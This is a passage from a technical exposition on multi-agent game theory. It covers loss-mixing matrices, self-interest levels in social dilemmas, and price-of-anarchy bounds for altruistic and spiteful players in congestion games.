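x1* = (1 − b)/(a + 1 − b) and x2* = (1 − a)/(b + 1 − a).

The first fraction is at most 1/2 when 1 − b ≤ a, and the second when 1 − a ≤ b. Both conditions amount to a + b ≥ 1. If the shares the agents keep add up to at least 1, both agents end up at or below 1/2; otherwise both end up above it. No budget-balanced matrix can therefore put one agent above 1/2 and the other below, which rules out half of the possible targets. This is the first of Kwon and colleagues' two results for the game.

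A designer can reach every target inside the two permitted squares. For example, to get x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2, agent 1 needs a relative weight of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and agent 2 needs 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) satisfy both requirements, and each row sums to one. On the borders, where exactly one agent is at 1/2, a designer can only get arbitrarily close to the target, for the same reason as in the case of the altruist and the selfish agent.

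By contrast, suppose the target is x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0. Agent 1 must weight agent 2's loss three times as heavily as its own, and agent 2 must put no weight on agent 1's loss. The weights on each agent's loss must sum to 1, so agent 1 has a weight of 1 on its own loss and needs a weight of 3 on agent 2's. Agent 2 would then need a weight of −2 on its own loss, but negative weights are not allowed.

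If the rows no longer have to sum to one, every target becomes reachable, which is Kwon and colleagues' second result. They call this relaxation "money burning", because part of an agent's loss can disappear from everyone's objective. It works because the equilibrium depends only on the proportions within each column. For any target (x1, x2), one can use the following matrix:

| | In agent 1's objective | In agent 2's objective |
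| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of agent 1 | (1 − x1)/2 | x2/2 |
| Loss of agent 2 | x1/2 | (1 − x2)/2 |

Substituting the first column into the formula gives x1* = x1, and substituting the second gives x2* = x2. Every entry is nonnegative, and each row sums to at most one. For the target (0.75, 0), the rows are (1/8, 0) and (3/8, 1/2), so seven eighths of agent 1's loss is no longer assigned to either agent.

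This relaxation has no downside when the weights only define objectives inside a program, because those objectives can ignore part of a loss. But if the agents actually pass rewards to one another, they must waste part of the reward to reach the target.

The proofs show that a suitable matrix exists, but not that agents will find it. Kwon and colleagues therefore also ran the matrix-learning algorithm D3C on a grid of targets, with three random starts for each. It came close to the targets in the two permitted squares. Outside them, its approximation got worse the further the target was from the permitted region. These results agree with the proofs, but only for a game in which each agent has a single best choice regardless of what the other does.

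Kwon and colleagues point out that if all agents start with the same loss, every budget-balanced mixture is a multiple of that loss. In that case, mixing leaves the equilibria unchanged and cannot steer the group towards a different goal.

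## How much self-interest many players can keep

In a game with more than two players, an agent that gives up part of its reward must also decide whom to share it with, and that decision can affect how much it keeps. Willis and colleagues measure this effect with two numbers, one for equal sharing and one for sharing in any pattern. Both apply to games in which each player either cooperates or defects and the players fix their shares before they play.

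### Two self-interest levels

The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation is dominant, if all players keep the same share and split the rest equally among the others. If players can instead give different amounts to different recipients, the general self-interest level, g*, is the largest value for which some matrix makes cooperation dominant while every player keeps at least that share of its own reward.

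Both levels are limits at which some player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, both players are indifferent when each keeps exactly 3/4 of its self-interest.

Suppose that, under equal sharing, a player gains G by defecting and the others lose H in total. The player keeps sG of the gain and bears (1 − s)H/(n − 1) of the loss, so it has no reason to defect if s is at most H/(H + (n − 1)G). The level s* is the lowest value of this fraction across all players and all situations in which a player gains by defecting.

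The level s* can't fall below 1/n, because at that share each player weighs everyone's losses equally, which makes cooperation dominant in any social dilemma with any number of players. The general level g* permits equal sharing among other patterns, so it is never below s*.

### The linear program

To find g*, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the n² entries of the mixing matrix A and one extra number, z. The program makes z as large as possible under four sets of constraints:

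1. Every diagonal entry A_ii is at least z.
2. Every entry lies between 0 and 1.
3. Every row sums to one.
4. For every player i and every combination of the others' actions, player i's mixed reward is at least as high when it cooperates as when it defects.

The number z stands in for the smallest diagonal entry because the minimum of several entries is not a weighted sum of them. The largest z that does not exceed any diagonal entry equals the smallest one, so maximising z maximises the smallest entry.

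To write out the fourth set, let Δ_j be the change in player j's reward when player i switches from defecting to cooperating. The constraint is

A_1i Δ_1 + A_2i Δ_2 + … + A_ni Δ_n ≥ 0.

The payoff table gives the Δ's, so only the weights are unknown. These weights all come from column i, so the program follows the A^T convention, even though Willis and colleagues' formula omits the transpose.

The fourth set of constraints makes the program slow to solve. Each of the n players faces 2^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions, which gives n × 2^(n−1) constraints: 12 for three players, 1,024 for eight and about 1.1 million for 17. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved one test game in 0.02 seconds with eight players and in 86 seconds with 17. Each additional player roughly tripled the time, and at that rate 30 players would take more than four years. A 30-player game also has about 30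 billion payoffs to store, so large games are manageable only if they have structure to exploit.

### Two three-player dilemmas

Two three-player extensions of the running prisoner's dilemma example show when free sharing helps. In both, a player gains 1 point by defecting and gives others a total of 3 points by cooperating. In the symmetrical version, the other two players get 1.5 points each. In the cyclical version, all 3 points go to one player, with player 1 giving to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1.

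With equal sharing, both games have G = 1 and H = 3, so each player can keep 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5 and gives 1/5 to each of the others. In the cyclical game, half of what each player gives away is wasted. Player 1's reward depends on its own action and player 3's, so giving player 2 a stake in it has no effect on what player 2 does. The linear program removes these gifts:

| | In player 1's objective | In player 2's objective | In player 3's objective |
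| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of player 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Reward of player 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Reward of player 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If player 1 defects, it keeps 3/4 of the point it gains and loses 1/4 of the 3 points that player 2 no longer receives, so it breaks even. No matrix that removes the gain from defecting lets everyone keep more than 3/4. If player 2 kept more, less than 1/4 would be left for player 1, who would then defect unless its own share were below 3/4.

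Without the transpose, player 1 would hold a quarter of player 3's reward, which player 1 cannot affect, and all three players would defect.

In the symmetrical game, letting players share freely does not increase the average self-interest they can keep. Player i cooperates only if the share it keeps is at most 1.5 times the total of the shares it receives from the others. Let K be the sum of the three kept shares. The players give the rest to one another, so the shares they receive total 3 − K. Adding the three conditions gives K ≤ 1.5 × (3 − K), or K ≤ 9/5, so the players can keep at most 3/5 on average.

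The players can still choose where to send the remaining 2/5, as long as each receives 2/5 in total. Player 1 could give all of it to player 2, player 2 to player 3, and player 3 to player 1. That matrix has as many zeros as the cyclical game's matrix, but nobody keeps more than under equal sharing. A sparse matrix raises the retained share only when some players' actions matter more to a player than others' do.

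### Larger groups

For n players, let d be the gain from defecting and c the total benefit that a cooperator gives the others. In the symmetrical game, both levels equal c/(c + d(n − 1)). In the cyclical game, equal sharing gives the same formula, but the general level is c/(c + d), whatever the size of the group. With c = 3 and d = 1, the retained shares are:

| Players | Equal sharing, either game | Free sharing, cyclical game |
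| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Under equal sharing, the fraction of its own reward a player can keep falls as the group grows, but the relative weight r it must put on each other player's reward stays at d/c, or 1/3, for every n. A player in a group of ten puts a weight of 0.25 on its own reward and about 0.083 on each of the other nine players' rewards. It keeps less than a player in a smaller group because it gives the same relative weight to more players. For a designer who sets agents' attitudes, cooperation is therefore no harder to achieve among a hundred agents than among two. If the agents actually hand over their rewards, each one in a group of a hundred has to give away 97% of its own.

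Whether r stays constant depends on how the benefits of cooperation scale. Apt and Schäfer analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives the full benefit to every other player, so that its total contribution grows with the group. They also give a formula for the public goods game of the previous section with any number of players. Converted to relative weights and retained shares, their results compare with the symmetrical game as follows:

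| Game | r, 2 players | r, 10 players | Share kept, 2 players | Share kept, 10 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator's 3 points divided among the others | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cooperator gives 3 points to each other player | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The three games are equally hard with two players but differ greatly in difficulty with ten. Apt and Schäfer also prove that, for any sequence of values, their measure follows that sequence in some family of games as the number of players grows.

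A single self-interest level also doesn't show when players would cooperate partially. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which estimates the symmetrical level in gridworld games by training agents, includes a public goods game in which the first part of each contribution earns a higher multiplier than the rest. Suppose four players face multipliers of 3 and then 2. Each player contributes the first part if all keep less than 3/4 of their own rewards, and contributes everything if all keep less than 1/2. The self-interest level is therefore 1/2, although giving up just over 1/4 of their rewards is enough for players to make the more valuable contributions.

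Most real groups lie between the symmetrical and cyclical games. Willis and colleagues also place the players on a circle, where each player affects all the others but the effect halves with each step of distance. With c = 3 and d = 1, the general level falls towards 3/7 as the group grows, while the symmetrical level falls towards zero. At the 3/7 limit, each player gives 2/7 to each of its two immediate neighbours and nothing to anyone else. A share given to a neighbour has twice the effect of one given to a player two steps away, and more distant players are motivated by shares from their own neighbours.

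Willis and colleagues suggest that optimal matrices may generally be sparse. Their evidence is thin because it comes mainly from games they built so that a few others matter most to each player. In a five-player test game without this structure, 6 of the 20 off-diagonal entries were zero.

### Unfair divisions

The linear program maximises the smallest retained share, regardless of who gets the rest. In another of Willis and colleagues' games, one player, the tycoon, plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, who play only with the tycoon. With ten players, the tycoon has to give each of the other nine a stake in its reward, so it keeps 1/4 and gives each of them 1/12. The others can't keep more than 1/4 of their own rewards either, because a stake of only 1/12 in the tycoon's reward would then be too small to stop them from defecting.

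However, each ordinary player needs to give only 1/12 of its reward to make the tycoon cooperate. That leaves 2/3 of the reward, which the player cannot keep without wanting to defect and cannot discard under budget balance. Willis and colleagues call this excess reward. If all of it goes to the tycoon, the tycoon ends up with 27 points and the others with 3 each, as if they had all cooperated without sharing. If the ordinary players divide it among themselves, the tycoon gets 9 and they get 5 each. Both matrices are optimal by the program's standard.

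The same problem arises with two players if one has more at stake. Suppose player 1's rewards in the running prisoner's dilemma are three times as large, so that mutual cooperation gives 9 and 3. Defecting now gains player 1 as much as it costs player 2, so player 1 needs equal weights on the two rewards to cooperate. Player 2 needs only a small stake in player 1's reward. The best matrix has each player keep half of its own reward and give the other half away, so player 1 loses its excess and both end up with 6. Player 1 could reasonably propose a different agreement, in which it defects, player 2 cooperates, and player 1 hands over a quarter of its reward. That would give them about 9 and 3, with almost no loss to the total.

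As a remedy, Willis and colleagues propose a fictitious player, the "lawyer", who collects the excess and distributes it by an agreed rule to those who cooperated. A player can then recover some of its own excess without gaining a reason to defect. In the example, the lawyer could give each player 2 points, for a final division of 8 and 4. Unlike simple reward sharing, this requires someone to observe who cooperated. It also leaves the players to choose a fair rule, and does not settle whether they would sign such an agreement.

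### Too Many Cooks in Prison

Everyone cooperating is not always the best outcome. Willis and colleagues build a three-player game, Too Many Cooks in Prison, by subtracting 1 point from every player in the symmetrical dilemma whenever all three choose the same action. They compare the game to paying taxes, where the government funds the most valuable projects first and wastes money if it collects too much.

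| Number of defectors | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

The group does best with exactly one defector. If the players share equally and each keeps slightly less than 3/5, a player prefers to defect when both others cooperate and to cooperate otherwise. This gives three equally good equilibria, one for each possible defector. Nothing in the game or the weights distinguishes the players, so they can't tell which of them should defect.

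When all players have equal concern and randomise in the same way, each cooperates with probability 5/6 in equilibrium, so exactly one defects only about 35% of the time. This confusion limits their average total to 6.25, which is more than the 6 they would get if all cooperated but less than the 7 they would get if exactly one defected.

A shared signal that names the defector would solve the problem, and equal sharing with a retained share of 3/5 would then be enough. Without a signal, the players can agree in advance that player 1 will defect, and choose an asymmetric matrix that makes this outcome dominant:

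| | In player 1's objective | In player 2's objective | In player 3's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of player 1 | 3/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| Reward of player 2 | 0 | 3/11 | 8/11 |
| Reward of player 3 | 0 | 8/11 | 3/11 |

Player 1 puts no weight on the others' rewards, so it defects. Players 2 and 3 put more weight on each other's rewards, and on player 1's, than on their own. They need such extreme weights because cooperation must be their dominant strategy, which means it must be their best choice even if player 1 unexpectedly cooperates. In that case, player 2 loses 2 points by cooperating and the others gain only half a point each. The retained share of 3/11 is below 1/3, the minimum for three players in a true social dilemma, because cooperation can lower the total reward here.

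If the players actually transfer their rewards, the defector ends up with the least. Player 1, who defects, earns 4 points but keeps only about 1.1, while the other two players end up with about 2.95 each.

A slightly weaker requirement lets each player keep 69% of its reward, instead of 27% under the first matrix. Defecting is never worse than cooperating for a selfish player 1, so the other players might assume that player 1 will defect. Their incentive to cooperate then has to hold only in that case, and the rows (9/13, 2/13, 2/13), (0, 9/13, 4/13) and (0, 4/13, 9/13) are enough to provide it. The final rewards are about 2.8, 2.1 and 2.1. Much of the reward that players give up under the first matrix therefore protects against a mistake by player 1.

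### The selfishness level as an alternative

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level requires only that one good equilibrium exist, so it doesn't account for the problem of choosing which player defects. In Too Many Cooks, a player who leaves the best outcome by defecting gains 1 point and lowers the total by 2. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2, which corresponds to r = 1/3 and a retained share of 3/5, the point at which the three equilibria appear.

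Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level also uses one weight for everyone. Willis and colleagues point out that such measures miss the extra self-interest players can keep in the cyclical game. The selfishness level there is also 1/2, equivalent to keeping 3/5, although the players could keep 3/4.

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows when meeting the weaker standard also makes cooperation dominant in two-player dilemmas. The paper sets S, the reward for cooperating with a defector, to zero. Altruism at the selfishness level then makes cooperation dominant in every game of Chicken, but in a prisoner's dilemma only if P ≤ T − R. Otherwise the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P and S of 5, 4, 2 and 0 fails this condition. Its selfishness level is 1/3, but cooperation becomes dominant only when each player adds twice the total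 reward to its own, which is six times as much altruism.

Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter version of their measure that would require every equilibrium to be a best outcome. They found it unpromising because it is often infinite, even in very easy games. For example, suppose two players each get 1 point if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium at any level of altruism, because a player who switches alone still earns nobody a point. Yet A is never worse than B, so it weakly dominates B even without any sharing.

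The selfishness level also has no fixed relation to the price of anarchy. Suppose each of ten players can either use a private facility that costs 1 to run or share a common facility that costs 1 in total, split evenly among its users. The best outcome is for everyone to share the common facility, and this is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But everyone using a private facility is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10 instead of 1, because a player who moved alone would still pay 1. Even players who cared equally about everyone's costs would have no reason to move first, because the total would still be 10.

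## Worst-case theorems: when more altruism makes equilibria worse

The calculations so far started from known payoffs, but a designer may know only what kind of game the agents will play, such as drivers choosing routes through some road network. Theorists therefore look for bounds that hold for every game of a given kind. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the highest price of anarchy of any game in it. A bound is tight if games in the class reach it or come arbitrarily close.

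Most of these theorems are about congestion games, in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. The game is linear if each delay is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that in linear congestion games the price of anarchy rises as players care more about one another.

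### Two drivers who avoid crowding each other

A game with two drivers and two roads, u and v, shows how this can happen. The delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Driver 1 can reach u directly but needs a private detour of length k to reach v, and the reverse is true for driver 2. The total delay is 2 if both take their direct roads (1 each) and 2 + 2k if they swap roads (1 + k each).

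Suppose the drivers have swapped. If driver 1 goes back to u, it joins driver 2 there and has a delay of 2. This reduces driver 1's delay by k − 1 but increases driver 2's by 1. If driver 1 gives driver 2's delay a relative weight of r, it has no reason to move as long as k is at most 1 + r. When k = 1 + r, the total delay in the swapped state is 2 + r times the total in the best state, so the worst ratio is 2 for selfish drivers (r = 0) and 3 for drivers who weight both delays equally (r = 1).

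With k = 1.5, selfish drivers have only one equilibrium, the good one. Once r reaches 1/2, the swapped state is also an equilibrium, with a total of 5 instead of 2. Leaving it takes two moves. The first raises the total from 5 to 5.5, and the second lowers it to 2. A selfish driver makes the first move because it saves that driver half a unit. A driver with r = 1 refuses because the move on its own makes the pair worse off.

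Chen and colleagues explain the general trend in the same way. One player's move can affect many others, and altruists give those effects more weight, so they stay in more states that a selfish player would leave.

### The smoothness argument

To prove a bound for a whole class of games, theorists use the smoothness argument, which Tim Roughgarden formalised and Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. It compares an equilibrium with the best state in four steps.

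1. At an equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to its action in the best state. Its own loss is therefore at most its loss after the switch, plus r times whatever the switch would add to the others' losses.
2. Adding this up over all players puts a ceiling on the total loss at the equilibrium.
3. The theorist then shows that, in every game of the class, this ceiling is at most λ times the lowest possible total plus μ times the total at the equilibrium, where λ and μ are constants and μ is below 1.
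4. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ).

For the two drivers, step 2 gives 2 + 2k ≤ 2(2 + r), which is the condition k ≤ 1 + r again.

In linear congestion games, the third step comes down to checking one resource at a time. Suppose that a resource's delay equals its number of users, and that it has x users at the equilibrium and y in the best state. A player who switches to it has a delay of at most x + 1 and adds 1 to the delay of each of the x others. A player who leaves it relieves x − 1 others. The required inequality is

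((1 + r)x + 1)y − r(x − 1)x ≤ ((5 + 4r)/3)y² + ((1 − r)/3)x²,

and it holds for all whole numbers x and y. The constants are therefore λ = (5 + 4r)/3 and μ = (1 − r)/3, which give a bound of (5 + 4r)/(2 + r).

The argument involves only one player switching at a time, so it also applies to agents that never settle on an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for the average total loss of no-regret learners, whose average mixed loss ends up no higher than the best fixed action in hindsight would have given them.

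### Four kinds of game

The effect of altruism on the price of anarchy depends heavily on the kind of game. Caragiannis and colleagues proved the first and last bounds below, and Chen and colleagues proved the other two. All four bounds are tight when every player has the same r.

| Kind of game | Price of anarchy | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
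| Cost sharing with n players | n/(1 − r) | n | 2n | unlimited |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each from a common list | 4/(3 + r) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

For linear congestion games, the bound at r = 1 is 3, and the two-driver game already reaches it. For smaller r, Chen and colleagues give a three-player game that reaches the corresponding bound. In the best state, each player has two resources to itself, one with delay (1 + r)x and one with delay x, so the total delay is 3(2 + r). In the bad state, each player uses one resource of the second kind alone and shares two of the first kind, so the total delay is 3(5 + 4r). A player who switched alone would reduce its own delay by r and increase the others' total delay by 1, so with relative weight r it is indifferent.

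**Cost sharing.** Players who use the same facility split its fixed cost evenly. Suppose ten players with r = 1/2 all use a facility that costs 20, although another would cost only 1. Each pays 2. A player who moved to the cheap facility would save 1 but raise the other nine players' total payment from 18 to 20. With r = 1/2, the player counts half of that increase as a loss, which cancels the saving, so nobody has a reason to move. With r = 1, nobody would move alone however expensive the shared facility was, because opening a second one adds to the total cost.

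In utility games, players choose resources that benefit the group, such as sites for facilities, and each resource adds no more than it would if fewer others had been chosen. Each player's payoff is at least what that player adds to the group's benefit. In Chen and colleagues' worst case, the group earns 1 point for each different item chosen. Player 1 must take item 1 or item 2, and player 2 can take item 1 or nothing. If player 1 takes item 1 and player 2 takes nothing, the group gets 1 point, and neither player can raise that by switching alone. However altruistic they are, they need to switch together to get 2 points.

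When every player picks one resource from the same list, the players are interchangeable, so they cannot end up the wrong way round like the two drivers. If a resource is too crowded, a single move can reduce the total loss, and a fully altruistic player will make it. A mixed population also does better with more altruists. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of (4 − 2p)/(3 − p) when a share p of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, which is 1.2 for an even split.

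These gains disappear if players randomise. Suppose m players choose among m roads, each with a delay equal to its load, and everyone picks a road at random. This is an equilibrium at every level of altruism, and the expected total delay is 2m − 1 instead of m. The gains also depend on players having a common list. Caragiannis and colleagues found that the bound returns to (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) if the lists differ.

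### The best equilibrium improves

The good state in the two-driver game is an equilibrium for every r between 0 and 1. More generally, altruism tends to add good equilibria as well as bad ones. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium in the ratio instead of the worst. Chen and colleagues prove upper bounds on the price of stability of 2/(1 + r) for linear congestion games and (1 − r)H_n + r for cost sharing, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With ten players, the cost-sharing bound falls from about 2.9 to 1 as r rises from 0 to 1.

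Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, found that the exact price of stability for linear congestion games is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + r), which falls from about 1.58 to 1 as r rises from 0 to 1. The price of anarchy rises by 0.5 over the same range, so the bound for the best equilibrium improves slightly more than the bound for the worst one worsens. Altruism therefore helps if something steers the agents towards a good equilibrium, but otherwise it weakens the worst-case guarantee.

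When r rises above 1, the price of anarchy and the price of stability both get worse. Caragiannis and colleagues' result, converted to relative weights, gives a price of anarchy of exactly 2 + r for linear congestion games when r is at least 1, the same ratio as in the two-driver game. This grows without limit as r increases, and Bilò's results show that the price of stability does too. When players each pick one resource from a common list, the price of anarchy for r above 1 is (3 + r)/4. It reaches the selfish value of 4/3 at r = 7/3, so in those games the worst case is still better with r between 1 and 7/3 than with selfish players.

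### Arbitrary matrices

So far, every player has put the same weight on every other player's loss. Bilò allows any matrix of nonnegative weights in which no player weights another's loss more than their own. The price of anarchy for linear congestion games is then exactly 17/3, nearly twice the maximum of 3 under equal weights. Some games come arbitrarily close to this value even when the relative weights are symmetric and all 0 or 1, and each player uses a single resource. If a player can weight another's loss more than their own, the price of anarchy is unbounded.

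The bounds are smaller for less irregular matrices. If each player gives all the others equal weight, but some players are selfish and others fully altruistic, Bilò's bound is 4. Chen and colleagues' bound for the same case is 7, but it also covers no-regret learners. For arbitrary matrices, de Keijzer and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of 7 that also covers these learners. Bilò leaves open whether learners can do worse than 17/3 or whether the bound of 7 is too high.

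An uneven matrix can also leave a game without a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Selfish congestion games always have one because they have a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as the moving player's own loss. Every improving move lowers the potential, so the moves must eventually stop. Bilò constructs a potential for linear congestion games with a mixing matrix if two conditions hold:

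- no player weights another's loss more than its own
- any two players have the same relative weight towards each other.

If either condition fails, some three-player games have no pure equilibrium. The second condition is unnecessary if each player gives all the others the same weight, even if that weight differs from player to player.

Hoefer and Skopalik (2009), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, also prove that an equilibrium exists in this last case, and that players who keep making improving moves will reach one, though it may take exponentially many moves. Their result requires linear delays. They give an example with nonlinear delays that has no equilibrium, in which three selfish drivers and one full altruist choose between two identical roads. The delay on each road is 4, 8, 9 or 11 when one, two, three or four drivers use it.

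1. With two drivers on each road, the total delay is 4 × 8 = 32.
2. The altruist moves to the other road, because three drivers on one road and one on the other give a total of 3 × 9 + 4 = 31.
3. A selfish driver on the crowded road then moves away to cut its own delay from 9 to 8.
4. There are again two drivers on each road, and the altruist wants to move again.

The cycle depends on a delay that rises steeply and then levels off. It cannot occur when each player picks a single resource and delays grow at a constant or increasing rate. On networks, however, even games with quadratic delays can lack an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game.

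### Large populations of drivers

Many of the bad equilibria above depend on each player being a noticeable part of the traffic. Other work treats drivers as a continuous flow in which each individual is negligible. For this case, Chen and Kempe proved in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) that if every driver puts a weight of at least β on the delay it causes others, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network. With a weight of 1/2, total delay at equilibrium is therefore at most twice the minimum, and this bound falls as altruism grows.

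That guarantee requires every driver to be somewhat altruistic. A population in which only some drivers are altruistic can do worse than a selfish one. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two units of traffic and three parallel roads:

| Road | Delay with load x | Who may use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + d | everyone |
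| 2 | x^d | everyone |
| 3 | 1 | only the drivers who stay selfish |

If everyone is selfish, one unit of drivers takes road 2 and the other takes road 3, for a total delay of 2. Now let the unit that cannot use road 3 become altruistic. On road 2, these drivers count their own delay of 1 plus the delay of d that they add for others, which equals the delay of 1 + d on road 1. If they all move to road 1, the selfish drivers on road 3 take their place on road 2. The total rises to 2 + d, and nobody's delay falls. The altruists are exactly indifferent between the two roads here, but if the delay on road 1 is slightly below 1 + d, they strictly prefer it and the total is almost the same.

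Hill and Brown prove that making more drivers altruistic never raises total delay if three conditions hold. The network must be series-parallel, meaning it can be built from single roads by joining networks end to end or side by side. All drivers must have access to the same routes, a condition the example above violates. Drivers must also be able to use every possible route, because a missing combination of roads can reproduce Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. In their example of a missing route, total delay rises from 4 to 5 when half the traffic becomes altruistic.

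The same risks apply to road pricing. A fully altruistic driver chooses routes as if paying a toll equal to the delay they cause others. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) therefore also applies its results on partly altruistic traffic to imperfect tolls.

### Spite and malice

Spite can sometimes get players out of a bad state that altruism would keep them in. The condition k ≤ 1 + r for the two drivers also holds for negative r, so at r = −1/2 the worst ratio is only 1.5. With k = 0.6, selfish drivers can get stuck in the swapped state with a total of 3.2. A driver with r = −1/2 will leave that state because leaving adds only 0.4 to its own delay, and it values the other driver's extra delay at 0.5. The other driver then switches to its own direct road, and the total falls to 2.

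Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Congestion games with malicious players*, found a similar effect in large populations. Their malicious player ignores its own delay and tries to maximise the average delay of the rational players, who each minimise their own. When it takes control of part of the traffic, the remaining rational players can be better off than before, which the paper calls the "windfall of malice".

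These cases show that spite can help, but they give no reason to expect it to. Milchtaich (2021) proves in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* that spite never helps in large populations where everyone has the same r, because total delay at equilibrium never increases as r rises from −1 to 1. For a finite number of players with linear delays, *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* provides the missing upper bound for strongly spiteful players.

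### From the worst case to a typical game

As Milchtaich points out, a different game may be the worst one at each level of altruism. The delays in the three-player game above, for example, depend on r. So a rise in the bound from 2.5 to 3 doesn't mean that altruism makes any particular game 20% worse.

Altruism can still do harm in a single game. In Milchtaich's example, two players choose from the same four combinations of resources, and all equilibria have a total loss of 15 when r is below 0.75. When r is at least 0.75, there is also a second kind of equilibrium, with a total loss of 16. The harm is greater in the two-driver game with k = 1.5, where the total loss in the worst equilibrium rises from 2 to 5.

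Milchtaich also identifies two conditions that together rule this out. First, players can get from any state to any other by changing one player's choice at a time, without the load on any resource ever moving away from its final value. Second, each additional user of a resource adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. When both hold, no equilibrium is worse than any equilibrium at a lower r, for r up to 1, and at r = 1 every equilibrium is optimal. The two drivers fail the first condition because, to swap back one at a time, they must temporarily share a road.

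Their bad equilibrium also depends on each driver having to move all its traffic at once. If driver 1 could send a small share back to u, each unit moved would lower its own loss by 1 + k and raise the other driver's by only 1, so even a full altruist would do it. Milchtaich proves that when players can split their traffic and delays are linear, more altruism up to r = 1 never raises the total. Unlike splitting, taking u with a small probability gains a driver nothing, because it still meets all of the other driver's traffic whenever it goes there.

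Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that reaches the worst-case bound, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best state. The theorem covers players who pay tolls, including a toll equal to the delay they cause others, which makes selfish players behave like full altruists. Hill, Collins and Brown conclude that such equilibria are probably rare and that players could escape them by randomising among equally good actions.

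A game from Hoefer and Skopalik shows how such an escape works. Player 1 can use resource 1 or 2, and players 2 and 3 can each use resource 2 or 3. The delay on each resource is proportional to its load, with factors of 8, 8 and 4 for resources 1, 2 and 3. If player 1 is on resource 2 and the others share resource 3, the total delay is 24, and no altruist can lower it alone. But player 1 is indifferent between its two resources. If it happens to switch, a second altruist can move to resource 2 and lower the total to 20.

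Bad equilibria can be less fragile in games just below the exact bound than in games at it. With r = 1 and k = 1.5, each of the two drivers strictly prefers to stay in the swapped state, because leaving would raise their mixed loss by half a unit. The loss in that state is still 2.5 times the loss in the best one. Hill, Collins and Brown also calculate how the bound falls as players more strongly prefer their equilibrium actions, but their theorem does not estimate how often bad equilibria occur in practice.

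How often agents reach a bad equilibrium also depends on where they start and who moves first. Suppose the two drivers start on the same road with k = 1.5, and a coin toss decides who may move first. Selfish drivers always end up with a total of 2, because only the driver on a detour wants to leave. If both are fully altruistic, either driver is willing to leave, so half the time the driver who is not on a detour leaves and they get stuck at a total of 5. For k below 1 or above 2, selfish and altruistic drivers make the same moves.

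## Would self-interested agents adopt the weights?

The results so far take the weights as given, but agents with different owners would have to choose them, and each owner would judge the choice by its own agent's original loss. Economists model this as a two-stage game in which the agents first commit to weights and then play an equilibrium of the mixed game.

In the continuous dilemma, choosing the weights recreates the original problem. Each agent's action depends only on its own weight, so agent 1's weight affects only the first term of its loss, x1² + (x2 − 1)². This term is the loss from its own cooperation, and any r above 0 increases it. The choice between r = 0 (selfish) and r = 1 (altruistic) is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent lowers its own loss by choosing r = 0, whatever the other chooses, but each has a loss of 1 if both are selfish and 0.5 if both are altruistic.

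### When caring about others pays

An agent gains from committing to a weight only if the weight changes what others do. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) separate a preference's direct effect, through the agent's own actions, from its indirect effect, through others' reactions. For a small weight, the direct effect is negligible because a selfish agent already plays its best action, and a slight departure from that action barely changes the agent's own loss. The indirect effect can be much larger, though it is zero in the continuous dilemma.

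The two-action games show both possibilities. Suppose that agent 2 is selfish and can see agent 1's weight.

- In the running prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 defects anyway, so a weight above 1/3 only costs agent 1 a point.
- In Stag Hunt, an agent 1 with r above 1/2 is certain to cooperate. Agent 2 then does best to cooperate too, and both get 4.
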